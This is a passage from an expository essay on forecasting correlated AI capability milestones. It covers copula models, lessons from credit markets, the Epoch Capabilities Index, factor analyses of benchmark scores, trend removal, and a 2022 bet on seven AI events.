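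The average correlation is less reliable when one group is much harder than the other. Suppose each physical milestone has a 10% chance, and the outcome correlation is 0.25 within each group and zero between them. AI needs at least three physical milestones to reach eight in total. The beta-binomial puts the chance of at least three at 5.6% using the physical group's correlation of 0.25, but at 3.2% using the list-wide average of 0.11. For Brundage, who needs at least two of the last four tasks, the correlation among those four matters more than the list-wide average.

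### Copulas and tail dependence

The factor models above use normal distributions for convenience, but the component probabilities don't require them. A copula lets a forecaster model how milestones depend on one another and combine that with any component probabilities. It is a joint distribution for variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1, and milestone i succeeds when its variable exceeds 1 − pᵢ. The one-factor model is a special case of the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated normal variables.

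*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) brought this approach to the pricing of credit risk. Li cites a 1959 theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar that any joint distribution can be written as a copula applied to its individual distributions. But many copulas fit the same individual distributions, so the modeller has to choose one. The joint distribution determines the copula uniquely if the variables are continuous, such as arrival dates, but not if they are yes-or-no outcomes at a single deadline. In that case, even a perfect record of which milestones were reached together would leave part of the copula unknown.

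Li modelled the time until each company defaults rather than whether it defaults within a year. The equivalent for milestones is a probability distribution over each milestone's arrival date. Each simulation run draws correlated normal variables, one per milestone, converts each to a probability with Φ, and finds the date by which the milestone has that probability of having arrived.

Modeling the dates when milestones are reached avoids a problem with modeling yes-or-no outcomes, which is that the correlation between outcomes depends on the deadline. In Li's example of two companies with a latent correlation of 0.1, the correlation between their yes-or-no defaults rises from 0.021 over six months to 0.038 over twelve. A forecaster likewise shouldn't use a correlation between milestone outcomes for 2027 to forecast outcomes for 2030.

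The choice of copula matters most for rare events. Suppose a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5 links two equally likely milestones, and AI reaches one of them. If each had a 10% chance beforehand, the other now has a 32% chance. If each had 1%, the other has 13%, and if each had 0.1%, it has 5%. The limit of this conditional chance as the events become rarer is called the tail dependence, and it is zero for a Gaussian copula unless the correlation is perfect.

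*Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) compares the one-factor Gaussian copula used in bank capital rules with the t-copula, which, unlike the Gaussian, has tail dependence. A t-copula starts from the same correlated normal variables and multiplies them all by one shared random number, so in some draws every score is extreme at once. This happens more often, and tail dependence is stronger, when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. With a latent correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the chance that one score is extreme given that another is levels off at about 25% as the threshold for "extreme" moves further into the tail, whereas under the Gaussian copula it falls to zero.

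If every milestone on a list has a 50% chance, switching from a Gaussian copula to a t-copula with the same ρ doesn't change the joint forecast. The cutoff for each milestone is zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number can't move it across zero. The switch does matter for lists of unlikely milestones, where it raises the chance that one breakthrough leads to several being reached together, and for lists of near-certain ones, where it raises the chance that several will be missed together.

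### The record in credit markets

Li's method became a standard tool for pricing collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). In the simplest kind, investors sell insurance on a slice of the losses from a pool of, say, 125 companies. The seller of the slice from 3% to 6% pays nothing until losses pass 3% of the pool, and pays no more once they pass 6%. The price therefore depends on the chance that total losses pass certain levels, like the answer to a threshold question.

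*Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) describes how the market used the Gaussian copula. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairwise correlations, and traders replaced them all with one number. They chose the number that reproduced the market price of one slice of the pool, but a number that matched the 3–6% slice could misprice the 6–9% slice, so no single version of the model described the whole pool.

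In work published in 2006, Brigo and colleagues also fitted more flexible models to all the slices together. The resulting loss distributions had extra bumps far out in the tail, so market prices implied a real chance of large clusters of companies defaulting together. Between 7 September and 8 October 2008, seven major financial institutions failed or came under official control, including Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual and three Icelandic banks.

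A model can pass ordinary tests and still miss clusters of extreme events. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette found that the Gaussian copula was compatible with most of the pairs of currencies and major stocks they tested. But the data were also compatible with copulas that have tail dependence, because most of the data came from ordinary days, which provide little information about extremes. They calculated that the Gaussian copula could miss as many as three in five of the extreme events that occur together.

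The data behind the correlations were also a problem. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, quotes a journalist's account of the crisis in which the correlations came from less than a decade of market prices, while house prices were soaring. Those data could not show how mortgages would behave if house prices fell nationwide. AI forecasters have a similar problem because the benchmark record covers years of rapid progress and no long stall.

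The crisis is not a clean test of the formula, though. Brigo and colleagues reject the claim that the formula brought down Wall Street, and point to fraudulent data, excessive borrowing and reliance on rating agencies, among other causes. They add that firms often valued the more complex CDOs, including those built from mortgages, with cruder methods than the Gaussian copula. The safer lesson comes from the mispriced slices, and a list of milestones can be checked for the same problem. Anyone with forecasts for several thresholds, such as at least three and at least eight milestones, can find the ρ that reproduces each forecast. If the values of ρ differ widely, a single correlation can't describe the forecaster's beliefs about the list.

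### Simulating arrival dates

A forecaster can also model the common factor as something that grows over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, is a natural candidate. Each milestone then arrives some time after the index passes the level that the milestone requires. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Start from the current value of the index.
2. Draw a growth rate, and let it change along the way to allow for slowdowns and accelerations. This gives one possible path for the index.
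3. For each milestone, draw the index level at which AI becomes capable of it.
4. Find the date when the path first passes that level.
5. Add a delay, drawn independently for each milestone, for the time it takes someone to build a suitable system and demonstrate it.
6. Count the milestones that arrive before the deadline.
7. Repeat the first six steps tens of thousands of times. The share of runs with exactly j arrivals estimates the probability of exactly j.

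Each run produces dates, so the same runs can be used to make forecasts for any threshold and any deadline. The milestones are dependent because they share a path, so a run with fast growth reaches all of them earlier.

Without the delay, and with normal distributions, this is the one-factor model in another form. If the index at the deadline has a standard deviation of s and each required level has a standard deviation of d, the latent correlation is

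ρ = s²/(s² + d²).

Milestones are strongly correlated when the pace of progress is more uncertain than the required levels. In mid-2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. If the growth rate has a standard deviation of 5 points a year and each required level has one of 10 points, then after one year the index's standard deviation s is 5 and the correlation ρ is 0.2. After two years, s is 10 and ρ is 0.5. Milestones are more strongly correlated for later deadlines because uncertainty about the pace accumulates.

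The result depends heavily on how uncertain the growth rate is. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their own scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is a standard deviation of about 10% of the growth rate, or 1.5 points a year on a trend of 15. Over two years, ρ would be only about 0.09, so the milestones would be close to independent. But the interval assumes a single straight trend, and they also found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A simulation that leaves out such breaks will understate the uncertainty and the correlation.

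Recent forecasts of the pace have also gone wrong quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, on the length of software task, in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

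### Which inputs come from data

Forecasters can use data to estimate the index's current value, its past growth and how well it predicts performance on existing benchmarks. The index level that each milestone requires is much harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues caution that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models score well enough on them to show where the curve rises. There is no curve for writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, so the forecaster has to guess the required level.

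The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how much judgement goes into forecasting even one milestone. The milestone is an AI coder good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors estimate the required level in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can do, the revenue of AI companies and the speed-up AI gives programmers, and combine the results in a weighted mixture. In a simple version of the third method, one author estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That author was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because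 the same person chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Errors in estimating the required levels may also be correlated. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at judging which abilities a task needs, so forecasters keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. If that is right, a forecaster who sets one level too low has probably set the others too low too, which drawing the levels independently would miss. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made a related adjustment in an earlier model, described in *Timelines Forecast*. They estimated how many months AI would need to cross each of several gaps between success on a research benchmark and superhuman coding, and drew those times with a positive correlation because the difficulties were likely to be related. They also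 disclosed a coding error that had shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) produces dates for several milestones from one simulated course of progress. It states that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The output is then adjusted by hand. In the 2026 update, one author lowered the model's 70% chance of an AI coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because the model seemed too confident.

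The 2026 forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A bet with a fixed deadline resolves whether or not governments intervene. A political slowdown would delay many milestones at once, so a forecaster who uses these dates unadjusted will overstate the chance of each milestone and miss one reason they might be late together.

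## How strongly benchmark scores move together

To use a factor model, a forecaster needs a value for the latent correlation ρ. Most of the data for estimating it come from benchmarks, because developers and independent testers have run hundreds of AI models on dozens of them. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding and reading, a common factor may affect scores in all three.

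A correlation from such a table shows which abilities have so far turned up in the same models. It is not itself an estimate of ρ, because ρ describes how the possible outcomes at a deadline differ, not how existing models differ from one another.

### From a table of scores to a common factor

Suppose five models rank first to fifth in mathematics, and the same five rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth in coding. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

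rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Four of the models are one place apart, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Researchers often prefer ranks to raw scores because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, which bends the relationship between two benchmarks.

Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, which is too many to take in one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, the next component captures the most of what remains, and so on. If every benchmark has variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance among n benchmarks is

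[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For 12 unrelated benchmarks the share is 8%. If they all have a correlation of 0.79, it is 81%.

Factor analysis is a close relative. It sets aside whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as its question format or marking errors, and models only what the benchmarks share. With a single factor F,

score on benchmark j = λⱼF + a part specific to benchmark j.

The weight λⱼ is the benchmark's loading. When the scores and F all have variance 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. This is the one-factor Gaussian model again, except that each benchmark can have its own loading λⱼ instead of the shared √ρ.

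### One large factor in recent data

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of 15 benchmarks. With the benchmarks sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

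Some of those pairs have only five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated benchmarks would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over 105 pairs is less noisy than any single pair's correlation, but it also depends on which models the testers chose. Models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost every benchmark, so including them raises the median.

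Two studies from 2026 used larger and more complete tables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The study chose how many factors to keep by parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real table with those that appear by chance in random tables of the same shape. Only one factor passed this test, and it accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor alone implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

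Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic tests do not. The study compared 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. Four of these were economic, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. The rank correlation between benchmarks was positive for every pair and averaged 0.79. The first principal component captured 79% of the variance, equivalent to 9.5 benchmarks, while random data would rarely give more than 1.8. The second captured the equivalent of 0.9 benchmarks, less than chance alone can produce. By this test, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

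These two results don't independently confirm each other, because both tables came from the same leaderboard, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Neither factor analysis included MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that uses images. Zhu excluded it because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66, but this left only text benchmarks.

Zhu got a different answer from another kind of test. He held back one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-back scores, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with tree-based methods, which fitted the data less well. They also improved the linear predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the information missing from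 the average is not specific to economic work. A pattern in the scores can evidently be too weak to count as a factor and still help predict how a model will do on a particular task.

### Why the number of factors differs

Earlier studies found quite different numbers of factors underlying benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied factor analysis to language models much as psychologists apply it to people. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, did the same with a wider range of tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

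| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Average correlation 0.56, three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Average correlation 0.73, one general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Average correlation 0.64, five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Eight factors |
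| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Average correlation 0.79, one factor |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for choosing how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that captures more variance than one average benchmark, together with a target of 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are few models relative to the number of tasks. In a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 tasks, it would keep more than a dozen. They also defined their factors as uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across all eight. They report that the structure held up when they changed the tasks and models, but they do not claim that eight is the correct number.

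Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that three principal components captured about 97% of the variance in their table of benchmark scores. One of the three could still be far larger than the others, so the 97% figure is not by itself evidence of three abilities.

The correlation between benchmark scores also depends on which models are sampled. Kearns's sample included models of widely varying size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). After he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. That is a serious objection for someone who wants to measure an ability separate from size. It matters less to a forecaster, because building larger models is one of the ways AI progresses, and anything that improves many abilities at once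 is a common factor.

Rescaling the scores can change how dominant the largest factor is. Kearns found that his dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, in a model that included size and stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the range. He attributes the split to including size, but a version that only stretched the scores gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). In Zhu's data, though, a similar stretching raised the largest factor's share from 75% to 92%.

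The correlation between two tasks can also be far from the average. In Kearns's study, scores on two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.11 between judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and working out who is lying in a chain of statements. For a forecaster with ten milestones, whether any of them are as weakly correlated as that second pair matters more than how many factors the literature supports.

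### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the dominance of one factor as its starting point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b(C_m − D_b)]).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A statistical procedure estimates all three together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, and gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

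The method can compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks. If model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. Chains of such links can connect models that have no benchmark in common, even models released years apart. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models, each with at least four scores.

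Epoch compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If the index grows by 15 points a year, as the AI 2027 group assumed in mid-2026, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML. For a milestone defined as a benchmark score, an error in the pace of progress therefore shifts the date by the same amount on either test, but an error in the required score shifts it much more on WeirdML.

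For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues found that predictions using one number per model explained 71% of the variation on average, and 81% for those with more than 40. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are partly circular, because the index is built from the same benchmarks.

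Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices therefore can't show whether the two fields advance at the same rate, although a sudden jump in one field would still be visible.

A single ability scale works less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both. A 2026 extension of the index gives each test-taker four ability scores: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent on long tasks, and older question-answering. It predicted held-back scores better than a one-number version did. But only 6% of its table contained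 data, and repeated runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with those assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently on the agent scale.

This matters for lists that use human standards, like Marcus and Brundage's. The index measures how hard tasks are for AI, and a task that few people can do isn't necessarily high on it.

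### What remains after the general component

In Epoch AI's component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component captured about half of the variance, a smaller share than in the studies of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Its weights were positive and fairly even across benchmarks of science, coding, mathematics and games. When many benchmarks have equal variance, the first component's share is close to their average correlation, so a share of one half suggests an average correlation of about 0.5. That is well below the 0.73 that Epoch found for its 15 benchmarks.

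The variety of benchmarks probably explains part of the gap. The component analysis included tests of watching videos, operating a computer and building a factory in a game, whereas the 15 benchmarks were those with enough models in common. The component analysis was also missing many scores, and Epoch estimated each one using a weighted average of the results from the five most similar models with scores on that benchmark. This method tends to hide a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses, so the true share of the general component could be even lower.

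The next component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant by parallel analysis, but it had a clear pattern. Its weights were positive for benchmarks where AI works as an agent, such as by doing office tasks or using a computer, and negative for tests of video, physical intuition from images, and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

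According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including the newer ones, did better on software than their general index would suggest. Claude's underperformance in math may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

Differences between developers matter less than they may seem to when forecasting what AI can do, because a milestone usually counts when any system reaches it. One company's weakness in mathematics doesn't lower the count if another company's model is strong in it. Weaknesses that all developers share would lower the count, but a components analysis can't detect them because it uses only differences between models, and there are none on a benchmark where every model scores zero.

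### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI calls its two explanations for a dominant general component the "deep" world, in which one ability drives every score, and the "contingent" world, in which developers invest in each ability separately.

Some AI advances have been confined to one task, while others have extended to many. AlphaGo defeated the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

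For a list of milestones, the difference lies in what a surprise on one task implies for the rest:

- In the deep world, a surprise on one task is evidence about all the others, including those that no developer is working on. If AI converts mathematical proofs into checkable form sooner than expected, a forecaster should also raise the chance of the Pulitzer-calibre books.
- In the contingent world, that inference is much weaker, because developers may invest in proofs and neglect novels. Milestones that developers pay for would tend to arrive together, and neglected ones would lag.

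Milestones would still be correlated in the contingent world, because funding would be a common factor. A collapse in funding could delay most of the milestones on a list together. It could also cause delays in the deep world, but each dollar spent there helps with every task.

The choice between the two explanations can change a forecast considerably. Suppose there are ten milestones, each with a 50% chance of being reached. If a forecaster leans towards the contingent explanation and lowers the latent correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of reaching at least eight falls from 27% to 16%. Neither correlation comes from data. A forecaster who is unsure which explanation is right can calculate the forecast under each and average the results.

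Epoch counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, since developers would have less reason to buy exercises for each industry if they had only one general ability to improve. Epoch notes that this evidence is not conclusive either, because training on those exercises might generalise well. The shrinking mathematics gap is also ambiguous, since Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics, or a rise in general ability may have improved its models' mathematics too.

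Epoch suggests that a better test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what developers trained their models on. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by adapting three that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes or symbols, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average result on these three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the deep explanation were right.

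The individual tests were less uniform. Scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. On the picture version of the box search, scores ranged from 0 to 1, and several models that could do the text version failed almost completely. This is weak evidence, because with only ten models a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. But the low correlation came from a test that used images, which the two single-factor studies had left out.

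### Gaps in the benchmark record

Most cells in these tables of benchmark scores are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills 19% of the table. Testers tend to run new and expensive benchmarks only on leading models, so the gaps are not random. Each way of handling them has a drawback. Keeping only complete rows, as Zhu did, reduced 421 configurations to 96 and limited the findings to models that someone had chosen to test on economic tasks. Filling the gaps with estimates adds scores that nobody observed. The index skips the empty cells, but to compare models tested on different benchmarks, it assumes that a single ability underlies all the scores.

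Developers also influence which scores are available and how high they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may publish only flattering results, so it runs its own tests and collects independent results to limit the bias. It also says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do so more aggressively. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, has a similar effect. Preparing a model for one popular benchmark raises that score without raising the others, which lowers the correlations, while preparing it for all of them raises the scores together and can be mistaken for general ability.

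Contamination can change the level of benchmark scores while barely affecting how models rank. Zhu mentions a price index built from benchmark scores in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998) but noticeably changed the index's annual movement. Milestones depend on the level, because AI has to be good enough to reach them, not just better than other AI.

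Benchmark scores are less informative at both ends of their range. When every leading model scores 96% or 97%, their order is mostly noise, which weakens correlations with other benchmarks. Errors in the questions can make this happen early. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers, and it rescales the scores to allow for them. At the bottom of the range, a benchmark is uninformative until at least one model starts to succeed on it.

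The choice of benchmarks also shapes the general factor. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their model. A collection with many mathematics and coding tests will therefore produce a general factor that leans towards mathematics and coding. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get noticed when the best models do badly on them, which may skew the collection the other way, towards tasks where those models are weak.

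The index's 59 benchmarks cover the Marcus–Brundage tasks very unevenly. Many test software skills, several test mathematics, and one tests understanding of long stories, which is close to the task of reading a novel. Only one tests creative writing, and its stories are short. FrontierMath's hardest tier contains research-level problems, but they have known answers, whereas a Nobel-calibre discovery is valuable because nobody knew the answer. None of the benchmarks involves a physical robot, which doesn't affect this bet but would matter for a list like the one Barnett and Besiroglu used, whose tasks involve dishes and a self-driving car.

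Benchmarks of economic work only partly narrow the gap. In a February 2026 Epoch AI report, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that these benchmarks cover a wide range of digital work, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A book or a scientific discovery takes months of connected decisions, and there are hardly any scores for estimating how success at that kind of work correlates with success at anything else. A forecaster therefore has to use correlations from much shorter, more easily graded work for milestones that involve books, screenplays or discoveries.

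## Whether milestones arrive together

In the one-factor model, ρ should reflect how closely forecast surprises are correlated, where a surprise is the gap between what the forecaster expected of a milestone and what happened. If one milestone arrives earlier than expected, this correlation affects how likely the others are to be early too. Researchers find a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmarks, but using that figure as ρ would be a mistake and would usually overstate how closely the milestones are linked. Much of the benchmark correlation comes from newer models beating older ones at nearly everything, which the forecaster already expects.

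### How a shared trend inflates the correlation

Suppose a tester scores models released over several years on two benchmarks. Each score is the sum of a time trend, which both benchmarks share, and noise that is specific to one benchmark. Let V be the variance of the trend across the models and σ² the variance of the noise. The covariance of the two scores is V, because they have only the trend in common, and each score has variance V + σ². So

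correlation = V / (V + σ²).

If V is nine times σ², the correlation ρ is 0.9, even though the noise on the two benchmarks is unrelated. Someone who knew the trend in advance would find the surprises uncorrelated. With ten milestones at 50% each, the chance of reaching at least eight is 5.5% when they are independent and 41% when ρ is 0.9.

Real surprises may well be correlated. If their correlation is s and the trend accounts for a share w of the variance, the observed correlation is w + (1 − w)s. An observed correlation of 0.7 could therefore come from surprises with a correlation of 0.57 if the trend accounts for 30% of the variance, 0.4 if it accounts for 50%, or zero if it accounts for 70%. Epoch AI similarly warns that, in its own figures, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath are highly correlated partly because the scores span a long period, although current models do differ on them.

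The forecaster can't ignore the trend, though, because nobody knows how fast it will continue. The same formula gives ρ if V measures the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend instead of past progress. Suppose scores rose steadily from 20 to 80, which gives the trend a variance of 300, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The past correlation is then about 0.9. Two forecasters with the same past scores can still reasonably choose different values of ρ. One whose uncertainty about next year's trend has a standard deviation of 6 points should use 0.5, and one whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of only 2 points should use 0.1.

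Milestones also depend on the best system at a given date, not on a typical model. Suppose one company's model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while a rival's model scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in coding. The correlation between the subjects across these two models is −1, but AI has passed a milestone of 85 in both. Record scores also provide much less data than the full set of model scores, because only a handful of a hundred models may set a record.

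### What remains after removing the trend

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how correlations between benchmarks have changed over time, using scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 22 had scores on all four benchmarks he compared across periods: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programs (HumanEval).

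| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. If he is right, AI abilities have become less closely tied, and older correlations overstate how much future milestones depend on each other.

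However, 64% from four models is weak evidence, because four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60% by chance. Krakauer ran a permutation test, which shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see what chance produces. The general component passed in the two middle periods, and no second component passed in any analysis. He could not run the test on the last period, because it has as many benchmarks as models, and he describes its apparent second factor as provisional.

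There is slightly more data on the decline between the two middle periods. With the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between them. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain this, because the models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasts about a year, and he estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so the trend could account for some of its higher correlation. The samples are also too small to measure the decline precisely. A correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, measured on seven models, is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.96.

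Krakauer also removed the trend directly, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date for the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance. The residuals were still positively correlated for every pair of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. He compares the 0.71 with an unadjusted average of 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% implies an average of about 0.87 before the adjustment.

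The figure of 0.71 could overstate or understate the correlation of surprises. The data mix large and small models released at the same time, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. A small model falls below the line on every benchmark, which raises the correlation even though this surprises no one. On the other hand, Krakauer fitted the lines in hindsight, which could make the correlation too low. If AI improved faster than anyone expected on all five benchmarks, the lines are steeper, and the distances from them don't include that shared surprise.

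Krakauer's partial correlations are weak evidence that models specialise, because his method would produce a similar average whatever the models were like. After he subtracted the first component from the original scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation, in which gains in one ability reduce another. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. Five quantities with that property have an average correlation of about −0.25.

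The differences in correlation between pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). Removing the time trend instead gave a similar ordering, with correlations of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.47 for the same pairs. An unexpected result in competition mathematics may therefore be a better guide to performance on hard science questions than on simple arithmetic. But even this grouping is unstable, since the partial correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods.

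### A bet on seven events

Measuring surprises directly requires recording forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. One well-documented case is a bet offered in April 2022. A post on the forum LessWrong had given a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated, and offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version running to 2030, at three to one in their favour. One person took each version, and they staked $500 on each.

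Within about a year, Barnett reviewed the list and wrote that he was shocked by his poor reasoning on almost every item.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run with 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing growth in computing power would be enough if it lasted another 3.5 years |
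| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | An expert may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Probably still a sound prediction |
| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

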